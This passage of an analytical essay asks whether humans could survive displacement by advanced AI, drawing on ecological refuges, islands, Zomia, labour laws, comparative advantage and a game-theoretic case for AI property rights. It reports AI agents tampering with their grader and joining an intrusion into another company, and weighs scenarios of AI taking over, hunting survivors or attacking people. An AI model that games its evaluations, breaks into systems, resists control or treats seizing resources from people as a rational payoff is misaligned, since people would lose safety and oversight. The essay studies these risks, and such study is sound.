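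*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that nothing in AI's development would create a desire for control, because developers select AI for usefulness, which tends to make it submissive. Recent evidence makes this look too confident. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 joined an intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This shows that choosing AI systems by their test scores can favour behaviour that nobody wanted, though it isn't evidence of a drive to dominate people.

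The patch model doesn't include motives, so displacement could happen whichever side of this dispute is right. Wheat is thoroughly domesticated, yet it has replaced prairie across much of North America because farmers keep sowing it. Obedient AI could likewise displace some people on behalf of others.

### What planning changes

Unlike a grass, an AI system might decide to leave room for weaker competitors, including people. Optimists argue that unequal powers often settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference, as people have with bees, jellyfish and plankton. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to avoid people as well as to remove them. This is a fair objection to treating extinction as the normal outcome, but people compete little with jellyfish or plankton for what they need. Human indifference has done the most harm to species whose habitat people wanted. In the models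 too, the weaker competitor is in danger only when it needs the same ground as the stronger one.

Leaving room for people can also put an AI system at a disadvantage against rivals that don't. The *Scientific American* essay describes two imaginary states run by AI, in which people no longer contribute to the economy. One state devotes itself to its people's comfort, while the other spends more on resources and technology, grows stronger and may take over the first. Rival AI systems could avoid this race by agreeing to share the Earth, but that could hurt people too. Weaker species benefit when members of the stronger species compete with each other, and AI systems that divided land and power among themselves would waste less on such competition.

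AI's dependence on people is the strongest reason to doubt that it is an ordinary competitor. Lo and Zhao studied how long dependence might protect people. In their model, an AI instance (a fixed amount of computing power) either spends all its resources on copying itself or gives up a fraction k of them to help people. In each AI generation, a shared failure strikes all instances of a family with probability q. Afterwards, people prefer to restore the instances that helped them. Helping therefore works as insurance, and families that help some of the time grow fastest in the long run. If people can tell perfectly who helped, and offer no other reward, selection favours helping in a share of cases equal to

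q/k − (1 − q)R,

where R is AI's ability to restore itself as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. The share is zero if this comes out negative. (Lo and Zhao write p for q and c for k.)

If failures occur in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, selection favours having 20% of instances help when AI cannot restore itself at all. That share falls to about 10% when R is 0.1 and to zero when R reaches about 0.2. So selection would stop favouring help while people were still about five times better than AI at restoring it.

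People may not survive even with some help from AI, because unhelpful AI does more harm as AI becomes more common. When AI can outgrow people without their help, early luck can decide the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulated histories, people grew fast enough in 52% to keep AI helpful and keep growing. A run of early failures slowed AI's expansion, which helped people.

In the model, AI cannot drive people to extinction if it cannot restore itself at all. As people decline, they repair less, AI collapses after the next failures, and people recover. Lo and Zhao stress that the model's quantities are hard to estimate and that its thresholds are not forecasts. The model also has no limit on land or energy. When people and AI coexist in it, both grow forever, so it can't show how they would share a finite landscape.

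The patch model gives the same result if AI can spread to new sites only when people build them. When people become rare, they build fewer data centres, AI's sites fall vacant without being replaced, and people can spread again. AI that depends on people in this way cannot eliminate everyone, though the only survivors might be the people who build it.

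## Physical refuges: could people live where an AI competitor does not?

Suppose AI no longer needs people to repair it, wins every site it contests and spreads faster than they can. Of the mechanisms that ecologists have described, that leaves the refuge. A physical place would have to meet four conditions to serve as one:

- The AI cannot use the place or does not need it.
- The place can feed a population that lasts.
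- What the AI does elsewhere does not ruin it.
- The AI has no other reason to enter, such as fear of what the people there might do.

All four conditions have to hold every year, so small risks add up. A refuge with a 1% chance of failing each year has even odds of lasting 69 years. For a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 9,500.

### A place that machines cannot use

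*Chthamalus*, the weaker barnacle in Connell's experiment, has a refuge high on the shore because it tolerates harsh conditions. People lack that tolerance. They need breathable air, mild temperatures, fresh water and regular food, while machines already work on the sea floor, in orbit and on Mars. People are therefore unlikely to have an absolute refuge.

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that some planets might suit people but make AI systems malfunction, and that humanity would need to find only one. They don't say what conditions would do this. Salty, humid air and electromagnetic pulses damage electronics more than bodies, but engineers already protect equipment against both.

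Conditional refuges are much easier to find, since most of the Earth's surface today lacks the power and transport that data centres need.

| Place | What keeps AI away now | What could end that |
|---|---|---|
| Remote islands | Distance, little power, no industry | Cheap robots and transport |
| Polar regions | Weak sunlight, ice, few roads | Use of wind, rivers or nuclear power |
| Underground | Cost of digging, little to gain | A need for cooling, minerals or shelter |
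| The whole Earth, if AI moves into space | More sunlight in orbit | A need for the Earth's minerals, or fear of people |

Whether the polar regions could be a refuge depends on technology. Bardi expects people to keep the temperate and polar regions, where solar panels yield less than in deserts. He adds that people there could use wind and geothermal energy instead, but so could an AI. In 2013 Facebook opened a data centre at Luleå in northern Sweden, about 100 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle, where outside air cools the machines and rivers supply the electricity. Living underground would be no safer, since a former mine in Norway also houses a data centre.

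### Livable places are useful places

*Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, by Turchin and Green, gives the most detailed list of what a human refuge needs. Their ideal island is several thousand kilometres from large settlements and away from shipping routes. It has fertile soil, fresh water, wood, ores, a source of energy, a harbour, stable ground and a mountain high enough to escape tsunamis. They picked out 15 promising islands from roughly a million.

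Energy, ores, a harbour and stable ground would also attract anyone who wanted to build a mine or a data centre. The first two conditions therefore conflict, because a place that can support many people in comfort is usually worth taking.

Turchin and Green's favourite refuge for long-term survival is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, which avoids this problem because it is poor. It is 3,000 kilometres from the island of Réunion and has no airport, and the return trip by ship takes 28 days. The main island covers about 7,000 square kilometres and has edible plants, 3,000 sheep and harbours in its fjords. Only about 45 people live there, at a scientific station. There are no large trees, so survivors who ran out of imported materials could not build ships and might never leave.

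New Zealand is at the other extreme. Turchin and Green think its 4.7 million people could maintain roughly mid-20th-century technology without outside help, though not an advanced computer industry. The country has farmland, minerals and plenty of energy, so an AI short of any of these would have reason to go there.

Turchin and Green put the smallest human population that could last at roughly 100 to 1,000 people. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, quotes earlier estimates that fewer than 100 founders settled the Americas and Polynesia. Those founders had whole continents or many islands to expand into, but chance can wipe out a closed population that has no room to grow, as in the patch model. Pitcairn, a small Pacific island with about 50 people, has supported its present community for around 200 years, but an earlier population there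 died out. Mammoths on Wrangel Island in the Arctic outlasted those on the mainland by thousands of years, but died out around 2000 BC.

People in a refuge may also lack the knowledge to survive. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead also quotes, doubts that 100 people could support even a farming society, and suggests populating refuges with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. Turchin and Green expect small groups to last only if they have survival skills like those of the Inuit or Polynesians, many of which colonization and globalization have erased.

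### Shelters for disasters that end

Research on human refuges has mostly concerned nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and volcanic eruptions. These disasters pass, so a shelter only has to protect people until they can come out and rebuild. Most existing shelters would therefore fail the second condition. Beckstead reports that Switzerland has enough bunker space for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. One American company advertises shelters that support their occupants for six months to five years. A US nuclear submarine carries over 100 people and can stay submerged for more than 90 days. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), also by Turchin and Green, proposes adapting such submarines to supply energy, oxygen, water and perhaps food for years, but even these would eventually need a harbour.

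Beckstead argues that a refuge is worth building only if a catastrophe happens, people in the refuge survive it, and they can then help civilization recover in ways that other survivors could not. He doubts that many disasters meet these conditions, because after most of them plenty of people would survive without a special shelter, including over 100 largely uncontacted peoples who already live apart from the modern economy. He classes runaway AI with alien invasion as "overkill", because a powerful hostile force could easily destroy any survivors.

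Turchin and Green think this dismisses refuges too quickly. They argue that a disaster just severe enough to kill everyone outside is more likely than a far worse one, so a modest shelter could be enough for some people to survive. They consider even a one percent gain in the chance of survival worth pursuing. That is a good reason to build refuges against pandemics, but a weaker one for AI, because an AI could keep getting better at reaching refuges after the first attack.

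For pandemics, the best candidates are large islands. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, ranked 20 island states with no land borders and more than 250,000 people, comparing them in nine areas, including location, population and resources. According to Global & Disaster Medicine, the aim was to find places from which people could rebuild a large-scale technological society, and Australia, New Zealand and Iceland ranked highest. Wilson told the press that smaller islands might well survive too, as Global Voices reports in *Is the Caribbean apocalypse-proof?* (2020). A later ranking on 14 factors, described by Newswise, also put Japan and Cuba in the top five. The researchers compared it with how the islands fared early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that the number of visitors and the distance to the nearest landmass mattered.

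An underground refuge could be more isolated than an island, but it has to get rid of its heat. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (2020) summarizes proposals to send that heat to the surface, into rock or groundwater, or into a glacier. Chemically synthesized food could replace farming. These measures don't help much against an enemy with infrared sensors, which can locate a settlement that warms the ground above it.

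### A threat that searches

A virus reaches an island only if someone or something carries it there, so keeping out visitors can be enough. In 1918, New Caledonia and American Samoa enforced strict quarantines and had no deaths from influenza. Land borders can work too. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes Baum and Adams's case study of China and Western Australia between March 2020 and January 2022. China had an estimated 1,358 COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people, against 98,556 in the United States. These refuges depended on continued controls. China lifted its controls in December 2022, and by late January 2023 a senior official at its disease-control agency estimated that 80% of the population had caught the virus.

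Having many refuges helps more against a virus than against an AI that searches for them. Suppose a pandemic has a 90% chance of reaching each of Turchin and Green's 15 islands, independently of the others. The chance that it reaches all of them is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, so at least one island probably escapes. An AI that decided to search the islands would search all of them, so their chances of escape would no longer be independent, and 15 refuges would be little safer than one.

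Remoteness has failed to hide people from human searchers too. German ships used remote islands in the Southern Ocean as secret bases during the Second World War, and the Allies sent cruisers to check whether any were hiding at Kerguelen. Commercial satellites now photograph nearly all of Earth's land every day.

Finding people takes fewer resources than reaching them, though. Turchin and Green suggest that a hostile AI might find that killing small groups in remote places would take too many resources if they posed no immediate risk to it. They warn that this could change over time. If the AI's resources doubled every year, a search that used 1% of them today would use about 0.001% ten years later. People's prospects are better if the attack ends by itself. In one of Turchin and Green's scenarios, a drone army receives a wrong command or a computer virus and attacks people indiscriminately.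 People on islands without robots could hold out until the drones ran out of fuel, batteries or ammunition.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, estimated the risks facing humanity. Some participants argued that AI was unlikely to cause extinction because the logistics would be extremely hard. They said that millions of people live very remotely and that an AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill them. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI specialists' was 3%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion.

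Judging by their forecasts, the superforecasters seem to have doubted that remoteness would protect people much from AI. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, at 2.13%, and extinction at about one sixth of that. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%. Their figure for extinction by nuclear war was roughly a tenth of the one for AI, which makes it about one hundredth as likely as nuclear catastrophe. These ratios are rough because they compare medians, but they imply that survivors would be far less safe from AI than from nuclear war. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this is because AI can deliberately hunt survivors down.

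Forecasters also last updated these estimates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the superforecasters assumed that AI with general human-level ability would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk. The tournament also counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained, so it would have counted 1,000 last survivors on an island as extinction, even though they might meet Turchin and Green's minimum for a lasting population.

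### The hills of Southeast Asia

People have sometimes lived for centuries beyond the reach of a stronger power. The political scientist James Scott described one large example in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009): Zomia, the highlands that stretch from central Vietnam to northeastern India and into southwestern China. The region covers about 2.5 million square kilometres and is home to roughly 100 million people from minority groups. Scott argued that many of their ancestors fled there over some two thousand years to escape the taxes, forced labour, conscription, slavery and epidemics of the valley kingdoms.

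Those kingdoms lived on irrigated rice, which grows in fixed fields and ripens at a predictable time, so officials could count and tax it. Rice was heavy and the oxen that hauled it had to eat, so a king's power weakened with distance, and more quickly uphill. Hill people moved their fields often and planted mixed crops. Roots such as cassava were hard for an army to seize because they could stay in the ground until needed.

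Scott's critics mostly dispute why people lived in the hills. The historian Victor Lieberman objected in 2010 that there was little direct evidence that hill people chose their homes and customs to avoid the state. He pointed to the interior of Borneo, where people lived in similar ways without a strong lowland state to flee. If he is right, geography and trade explain more of hill life than Scott allowed. The highlands would still be a refuge in the ecological sense, but weaker evidence that people can design a way of life to keep a stronger power out.

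Scott said his account stopped applying around 1950. Roads, railways, telephones and aircraft let governments reach the hills cheaply, and they wanted to secure borders, obtain timber and minerals, and settle lowlanders there. Large numbers of lowlanders then moved uphill. The highlands had been a refuge only because transport was expensive, and they lasted so long because its cost fell slowly. An AI competitor that improved its machines within years would give people much less time.

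The comparison also fails on labour. The valley kingdoms were short of workers, so they raided the hills for captives and also traded with the people there. An AI that needed no human labour would have no reason to do either.

A few places still shelter people from states, as Scott's hills once did. On North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, probably fewer than 100 people live without outside contact and attack outsiders who land. They survived the 2004 tsunami apparently unharmed. India could occupy the island in a day, so their isolation depends on India choosing to stay away and to keep others out, including by law.

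### Ruin from a distance

An AI could destroy a refuge without entering it. Native flowers in California declined partly because grasses filled the land between their refuges. People on an island also depend on the air, climate and sea they share with the rest of the planet.

Heat is one example. The Earth absorbs about 122 million gigawatts of sunlight. If machines released another 1% of that as heat, from nuclear reactors or energy beamed down from orbit, the planet would warm by about 2 °C. That much heat is roughly 350 times the world's present electricity use. If AI's power demand kept doubling every year, it would reach that level in about 17 years. Ten times as much heat could warm the planet by 15 to 20 °C, if the climate kept responding in proportion. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that the Earth would absorb anyway.

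Turchin and Green considered extreme warming from other causes and thought people might survive on mountainous polar islands or on high plateaus such as those of the Himalayas, where the air would stay cool enough for sweating to work. The remaining refuges would be few, small and far apart.

Losing sunlight is another threat. If an AI enclosed the Sun in solar collectors inside the Earth's orbit, the collectors would turn nearly all sunlight into waste heat. The Earth could receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared radiation that plants cannot use. Outdoor farming would end everywhere at the same time, including in hidden refuges.

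An AI's move into space therefore protects the Earth only if the AI takes some care as it grows. Bardi expects that it would, partly because living cells might make some compounds better than factories in orbit could. An AI that wanted those compounds would have a reason to stabilize the climate and preserve the biosphere, but not necessarily to preserve people.

### What would it cost to leave people alone?

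If nearly every refuge is conditional, much depends on whether an AI that neither loved nor hated people would let them live. One side of the debate starts from how little this would cost. The Earth is a disc of radius 6,371 kilometres as seen from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres away, so it intercepts

(6,371 / (2 × 149,600,000))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's output. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose less than half a billionth of its power. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt have argued that even a very slight concern for people could be enough to make an AI pay a cost this small.

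The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that such concern might arise because AI systems learn from human writing and developers try, if imperfectly, to give them human values. Most people would not want an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses to die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources, and AI might regard people in the same way. The essay also argues that a far superior AI would have no use for people and so no motive to exploit them as farmers exploit animals. People would live well but keep only a tiny share of the universe, with no prospect of more.

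Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reply that leaving Earth alone would still take some of an AI's resources, even if very little. In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky compared asking an AI to leave Earth its sunlight to asking a billionaire with $170 billion for $77, which he could easily afford but would still refuse. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* noted that a billionaire faces far more requests than he could meet, whereas humanity is a single, conspicuous case. That weakens the analogy but doesn't show that an AI would care at all.

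Human behaviour towards other species is evidence both for and against an AI leaving people a place to live. *Financing Nature* (2020) estimated that the world spent $124 to $143 billion on biodiversity in 2019, about 0.15% of its economic output. That share is over three million times the share of the Sun's output that the Earth would need. An AI that cared about people a millionth as much as people care about nature could therefore leave the Earth its sunlight. But people still drive species extinct by taking over their land.

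The same problem could arise with AI, because the cost depends on what is scarce when it makes its choice:

| What the AI has to draw on | Share it gives up by leaving the Earth alone |
|---|---|
| The Earth only | All of it |
| The mass of the four rocky planets | About half |
| The mass of all eight planets | About 0.2% |
| The Sun's output | 0.000000045% |

An AI starts on the Earth, at the top of the table. Another participant in the discussion argued that using the Earth first could speed up everything that followed, and that an impatient AI might value its immediate goals above a slight wish to see people survive. But leaving some islands or forests alone would mean giving up much less than leaving the whole planet alone, so the early stage does not rule out small refuges. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* itself places the main danger of extinction in this transitional period,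 before the AI's advantage is overwhelming.

Slight concern might also fail to protect the people now alive. The essay suggests that an AI unwilling to devote many resources to them could let them die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if an AI cared at all, it might care about something only loosely like human welfare, which it could achieve without keeping people around.

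Yudkowsky and Soares also give two reasons an AI might harm people that don't depend on how much sunlight it would lose by sparing them. People could build a rival AI, and they could die as a side effect of the first AI's industry. The first reason matters for refuges because the ability to rebuild a technological society, which Boyd and Wilson looked for in an island, would make its people dangerous to an AI. New Zealand would be a better place to live than Kerguelen but a more likely target, while a few hundred farmers on Kerguelen would pose almost no threat and would have the best chance of being ignored.

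Christiano's side of the argument still allows a substantial chance of disaster. In 2023 he put the chance that AI systems would take over at 22%, and the chance that most people would die because of a takeover at 11%, which implies that most people would survive in about half of takeovers. These figures are personal judgments, and no experiment has tested how a far more capable AI would treat people it no longer needed.

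### Where survival stories put refuges

Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity could survive AI. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, or people might ban it before it does. Powerful AI might lack the goal of destroying people, or people might reliably detect and disable any AI that had that goal. Refuges belong to the third scenario, which they call alignment. It requires only an AI indifferent enough to leave people alone, perhaps because it cares about mathematics or exploring space. They imagine one version in which AI controls the Earth and people live in a kind of "wildlife refuge", and another in which people escape to Mars or keep fleeing in spaceships.

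They see four obstacles to such indifference. Companies build AI to compete for them, which brings it into conflict with other people. Almost any goal requires resources, and people's attempts to control AI give it a reason to resist. Existing methods for shaping its goals are weak. The fourth obstacle bears most directly on hopes that AI will leave for space. If an indifferent AI left the Earth, companies would go back to building one they could profit from, so the Earth would be a refuge only from the AI that left. An AI that foresaw this might not leave people free to build a competitor.

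Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk of humanity's destruction by multiplying the chances that each of four survival stories fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The risk is about 66% if each has a 10% chance, and one in ten thousand if each has a 90% chance. They think a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Since refuges are part of the alignment story, adding them as a fifth chance of survival would count them twice.

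In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the mathematician Olle Häggström lists three ways to avoid catastrophe: a technical obstacle that stops AI from advancing, an alignment problem that turns out to be easy, and an enforced moratorium. None of them is a refuge, though he doesn't claim the list is complete. He gives no probability for any of the three, but sees a real risk that AI wipes out humanity by the early 2030s.

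Living in refuges might not count as survival anyway. Cappelen and colleagues count a drastic, lasting fall in population, or the loss of any meaningful control over one's own life, as failures alongside extinction. A few thousand people on scattered islands would meet the first criterion for failure, and people in a well-kept reserve might meet the second. FRI's later *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* used a similarly broad idea of harm. It asked people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. Their median answers were 40% and 30% respectively, although the two groups had disagreed sharply about existential catastrophe by 2100.

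## Institutional refuges: could rules, property or reserved roles protect people?

An institutional refuge is a conditional refuge that a law, property right or custom keeps for people, even though AI could do the work or use the land. For example, a city that licensed only human taxi drivers would give them a refuge from driverless cars that could serve the same passengers. Unlike physical refuges, which tend to be poor ground, institutional refuges can include good land and well-paid work, but they last only as long as someone upholds the rule.

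It also has to meet four conditions:

- People can tell when AI has crossed the boundary.
- The enforcer is stronger than whoever would gain by crossing it.
- The people inside can make a living there.
- The place can hold its own beside neighbours that let AI in.

The condition about neighbours gets harder to meet as the refuge grows. Suppose one country reserves so much work for people that its economy grows by only 2% a year, while a neighbour that lets AI do everything grows by 10%. If the neighbour started with a tenth of the first country's output, it would catch up in about 30 years. After that, it could outbid the first country for land and energy, and pay for a larger army. A country that reserves only a few occupations gives up little growth but shelters few people.

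### Roles reserved by law

Lawmakers have begun to write such rules. In August 2025 the governor of Illinois signed a law reserving therapy for licensed professionals (state licensing department, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each.

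The act reserves only part of a therapist's job for people. AI may still schedule appointments, send bills, keep therapy notes and look for trends in anonymized data. If these tools let each therapist see a third more clients, a quarter fewer therapists could meet the same demand. The act also exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. It regulates those who offer therapy, so it does not stop anyone from confiding in a general chatbot. Its stated purpose is to protect patients from unqualified providers, whether human or AI, and any protection for therapists' jobs is a side effect.

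From July 2027, California's *SB 947* (2026), whose text CalMatters publishes, will bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer who relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, using evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews, and must tell the employee afterwards. The penalty is $500 per violation. The office of the bill's author said in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) that it would be the first such law in the United States.

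| Rule | What it reserves for people | What AI may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, therapy | Talking with clients, deciding on treatment, approving plans | Scheduling, billing, notes, drafts that a professional approves |
| California, dismissals | Confirming a dismissal or disciplinary decision | Scoring workers, recommending dismissal, doing the job afterwards |

The California law does not prevent an employer from replacing its staff with AI, as long as a person makes the decision. It also creates little work for people. If a large company's software recommended 1,000 dismissals a year and each took a reviewer half an hour, the reviews would take 500 hours, or about a quarter of one full-time job.

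The protection also shrank before it became law. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025, partly because he thought its requirement to warn workers in advance was too burdensome, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026). Legislators dropped that requirement. An early version of the new bill required notice whenever software helped with a decision, covered the "deactivation" of workers and let workers sue for damages. The final law requires notice only when the employer relies primarily on the software, omits deactivation and leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. It does not apply to some defence and aircraft work, or where a union contract waives it and protects workers from algorithmic management in another way.

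Its boundary is also unclear. Fisher Phillips noted of the vetoed bill, in *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, that nobody had explained where relying "primarily" on a system becomes relying "solely" on it. The new law uses both words. A manager who approves every recommendation after a glance at the file might comply, though the software would in effect be deciding.

Both laws can work because today's offenders would be companies and professionals, whom a state can fine. But neither covers enough work to support many people. Therapists make up at most about one in a hundred American workers, so to shelter most of the workforce, a government would have to reserve a large part of the economy and accept slower growth as a result.

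### Paid work while AI is scarce

People might keep paid work without any reserved roles. The economist Noah Smith argued this from comparative advantage in *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* (2024). *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates the idea with a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. The lawyer hires the slower accountant because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost work.

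Unlike the lawyer, AI can copy itself, so it isn't short of time, but it may be short of chips. Suppose an hour of AI capacity can produce 100 reports or 10 repairs, while a person can produce one report or one repair in an hour. AI is better at both, but it gives up ten reports for each repair it makes, while a person gives up only one. The AI's owner and the person therefore both gain if they trade a repair for more than one report and fewer than ten.

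The person's pay depends on the value of AI capacity. If a report sells for $2, an hour of AI capacity is worth $200. The AI could make a repair for a tenth of that, so the person can charge up to $20 an hour. If AI capacity becomes so plentiful that a report sells for 10 cents, an hour of it is worth $10, and the person can charge at most $1 an hour. The person still has the comparative advantage in repairs, because the ratios have not changed, but may no longer be able to live on the pay.

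Comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade, but not a wage that people can live on, as Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He argued that adding a vast supply of AI workers could lower the value of each worker's labour. New technology might raise it again, but not necessarily enough. Horses show what can happen when a worker's upkeep costs more than its work is worth. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people can own property and vote, so the comparison is also an argument for institutions.

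Low money wages would matter less if AI made necessities cheap too. A person on $1 an hour could live well if food and housing cost a twentieth of what they do now. Such a fall in prices is plausible for medicine or clothing, but food and housing need land and energy, which AI also needs. Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails if energy is what limits AI, because AI could then make more productive use of the energy that keeps workers alive. In that case, they write, AI's incentive would be to "let humans starve in the dark."

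By a rough calculation, people would do badly in such a contest. A person eats about 2.8 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day. If a field yields twenty times as much energy under solar panels as it does as food, the land that feeds one worker could supply 56 kilowatt-hours a day, enough to run seven one-kilowatt robots for eight hours each. If robots were cheap and each could do the worker's job, the landowner would earn far more from panels than from feeding the worker. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether chips or energy runs short first, and a chip shortage may not last. A government could also reserve some land and energy for people, as another institutional refuge.

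Comparative advantage resembles the spatial storage effect, because in both cases the stronger competitor crowds into the places or tasks that suit it best. Unlike the storage effect, trade can help even a party that is worse at everything. But people could gain from every trade and still earn too little to raise children.

Crowding also works differently for AI. Crowding protects the rare plant because a competitor that crowds itself in the sun can't send more of its seeds to the shade. The owner of an AI system, however, can move it. Once AI has filled the best-paid work and another hour there earns less, the owner will put the AI's next hour into jobs that people still do.

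So far, the evidence points to fewer openings for beginners rather than mass dismissals. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated an earlier Stanford study and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Because AI was not assigned to occupations at random, other causes, such as higher interest rates or companies correcting earlier overhiring, could explain part of the gap.

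In the patch model, this looks like established workers holding their patches while newcomers fail to colonize new ones. An occupation can decline slowly this way. If it stopped hiring and a fortieth of its original workers retired each year, half would remain after 20 years. Counting the people employed would then overstate the occupation's prospects, as counting an island's long-lived trees can overstate theirs.

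Salib and Goldstein also describe an effect that could help people, which economists call cost disease or the Baumol effect. When technology makes some goods much cheaper, spending can shift towards work that has not become more productive. This is why farming and manufacturing shrank as shares of the economy in the 20th century. If customers insisted on human nurses, musicians or priests, these occupations could take up a growing share of spending. How many people they could support would depend on how willing customers were to accept AI instead.

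### When the institutions stop needing people

Any reserved role or guaranteed income relies on a government that keeps the rule in force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over that government through ordinary incentives, even if AI improves gradually and no system is hostile or seizes power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these functions one by one, the institutions have less reason to respond to people.

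Taxes on individual incomes and payrolls supply more than four fifths of US federal revenue, so the government depends heavily on people having jobs. If wages collapsed and AI companies paid most of the tax, the government would risk its budget by offending those companies but only an election by offending voters. Voters could still win a dispute with the companies, but they could no longer put pressure on the government by withholding work or taxes. The companies could also use their wealth to influence what voters see and whom they elect, so losing economic power would make it harder for people to keep political power.

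People might at first receive generous benefits and live better than they do now, while having less and less say over whether the benefits continued. They would still have a refuge, but someone else would control it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the last steps of this scenario, in which AI spreads through the economy, people lose the jobs that supported them, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the risk reduction would have to happen late in the process, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. The institutions responsible for this would be the same ones that the process weakens.

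The scenario assumes that nothing interrupts progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for sharing this assumption. Lost jobs could instead provoke strikes, elections or unrest that slow AI's spread while people still have leverage. The California law is weak evidence for both sides, because public concern did produce a rule, but the rule lost much of its force before anyone had to comply.

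If people did lose their leverage, their survival would depend on whether AI systems, or their owners, cared about them. The previous section described how few resources a powerful AI might have to give up to spare humanity. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* called a balance in which people survive without power "very fragile". People would die out if AI valued them slightly less than other uses of the resources they needed, and AI would share power with them if it valued them somewhat more, so they would survive without power only in the narrow range between.

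### Giving AI a stake in the rules

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them, as companies can, so that peace benefits both sides. They are concerned with AI that pursues its own long-term goals, some of which conflict with people's. Under present law such an AI would be its developer's property, and the developer would have good reason to shut it down or retrain it. Threatening to punish the AI would achieve little, because it would already expect to lose everything, but property and contracts would give it something to lose.

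They model the present situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which, whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, although both would do better if neither attacked. The payoffs in the model are illustrative.

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

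A peace treaty would not solve this, because the winner of a war would also control the courts. Small contracts avoid the problem because a court could enforce them. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for an hour of computing. In the model, each side gains 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have taken by attacking a peaceful partner. If both sides expect to trade for that long, neither does better by attacking.

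Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean that peace needs more exchanges. That is true only if discounting is slight. If each exchange counts for a fraction d less than the one before, endless trade is worth at most 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. At higher rates, no number of exchanges is enough. Peace therefore requires each exchange to be worth enough relative to what an attacker could seize, and AI's growing power could make seizure more profitable.

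Trust matters as well, because both lasting trade and mutual attack are stable outcomes in the model. Let V be the total value of trade to each side. If an AI thinks there is a probability p that people will keep trading rather than attack, it expects pV from trading and 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p) from attacking. Trading is better only if

p > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

After 1,667 exchanges, V is only 5,001, so the AI would have to be 99.9% sure of people's good faith. After 3,000 exchanges, V is 9,000 and the AI would need to be only 20% sure. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate. This seems right if the gains from trade are large, because modest trust would then be enough.

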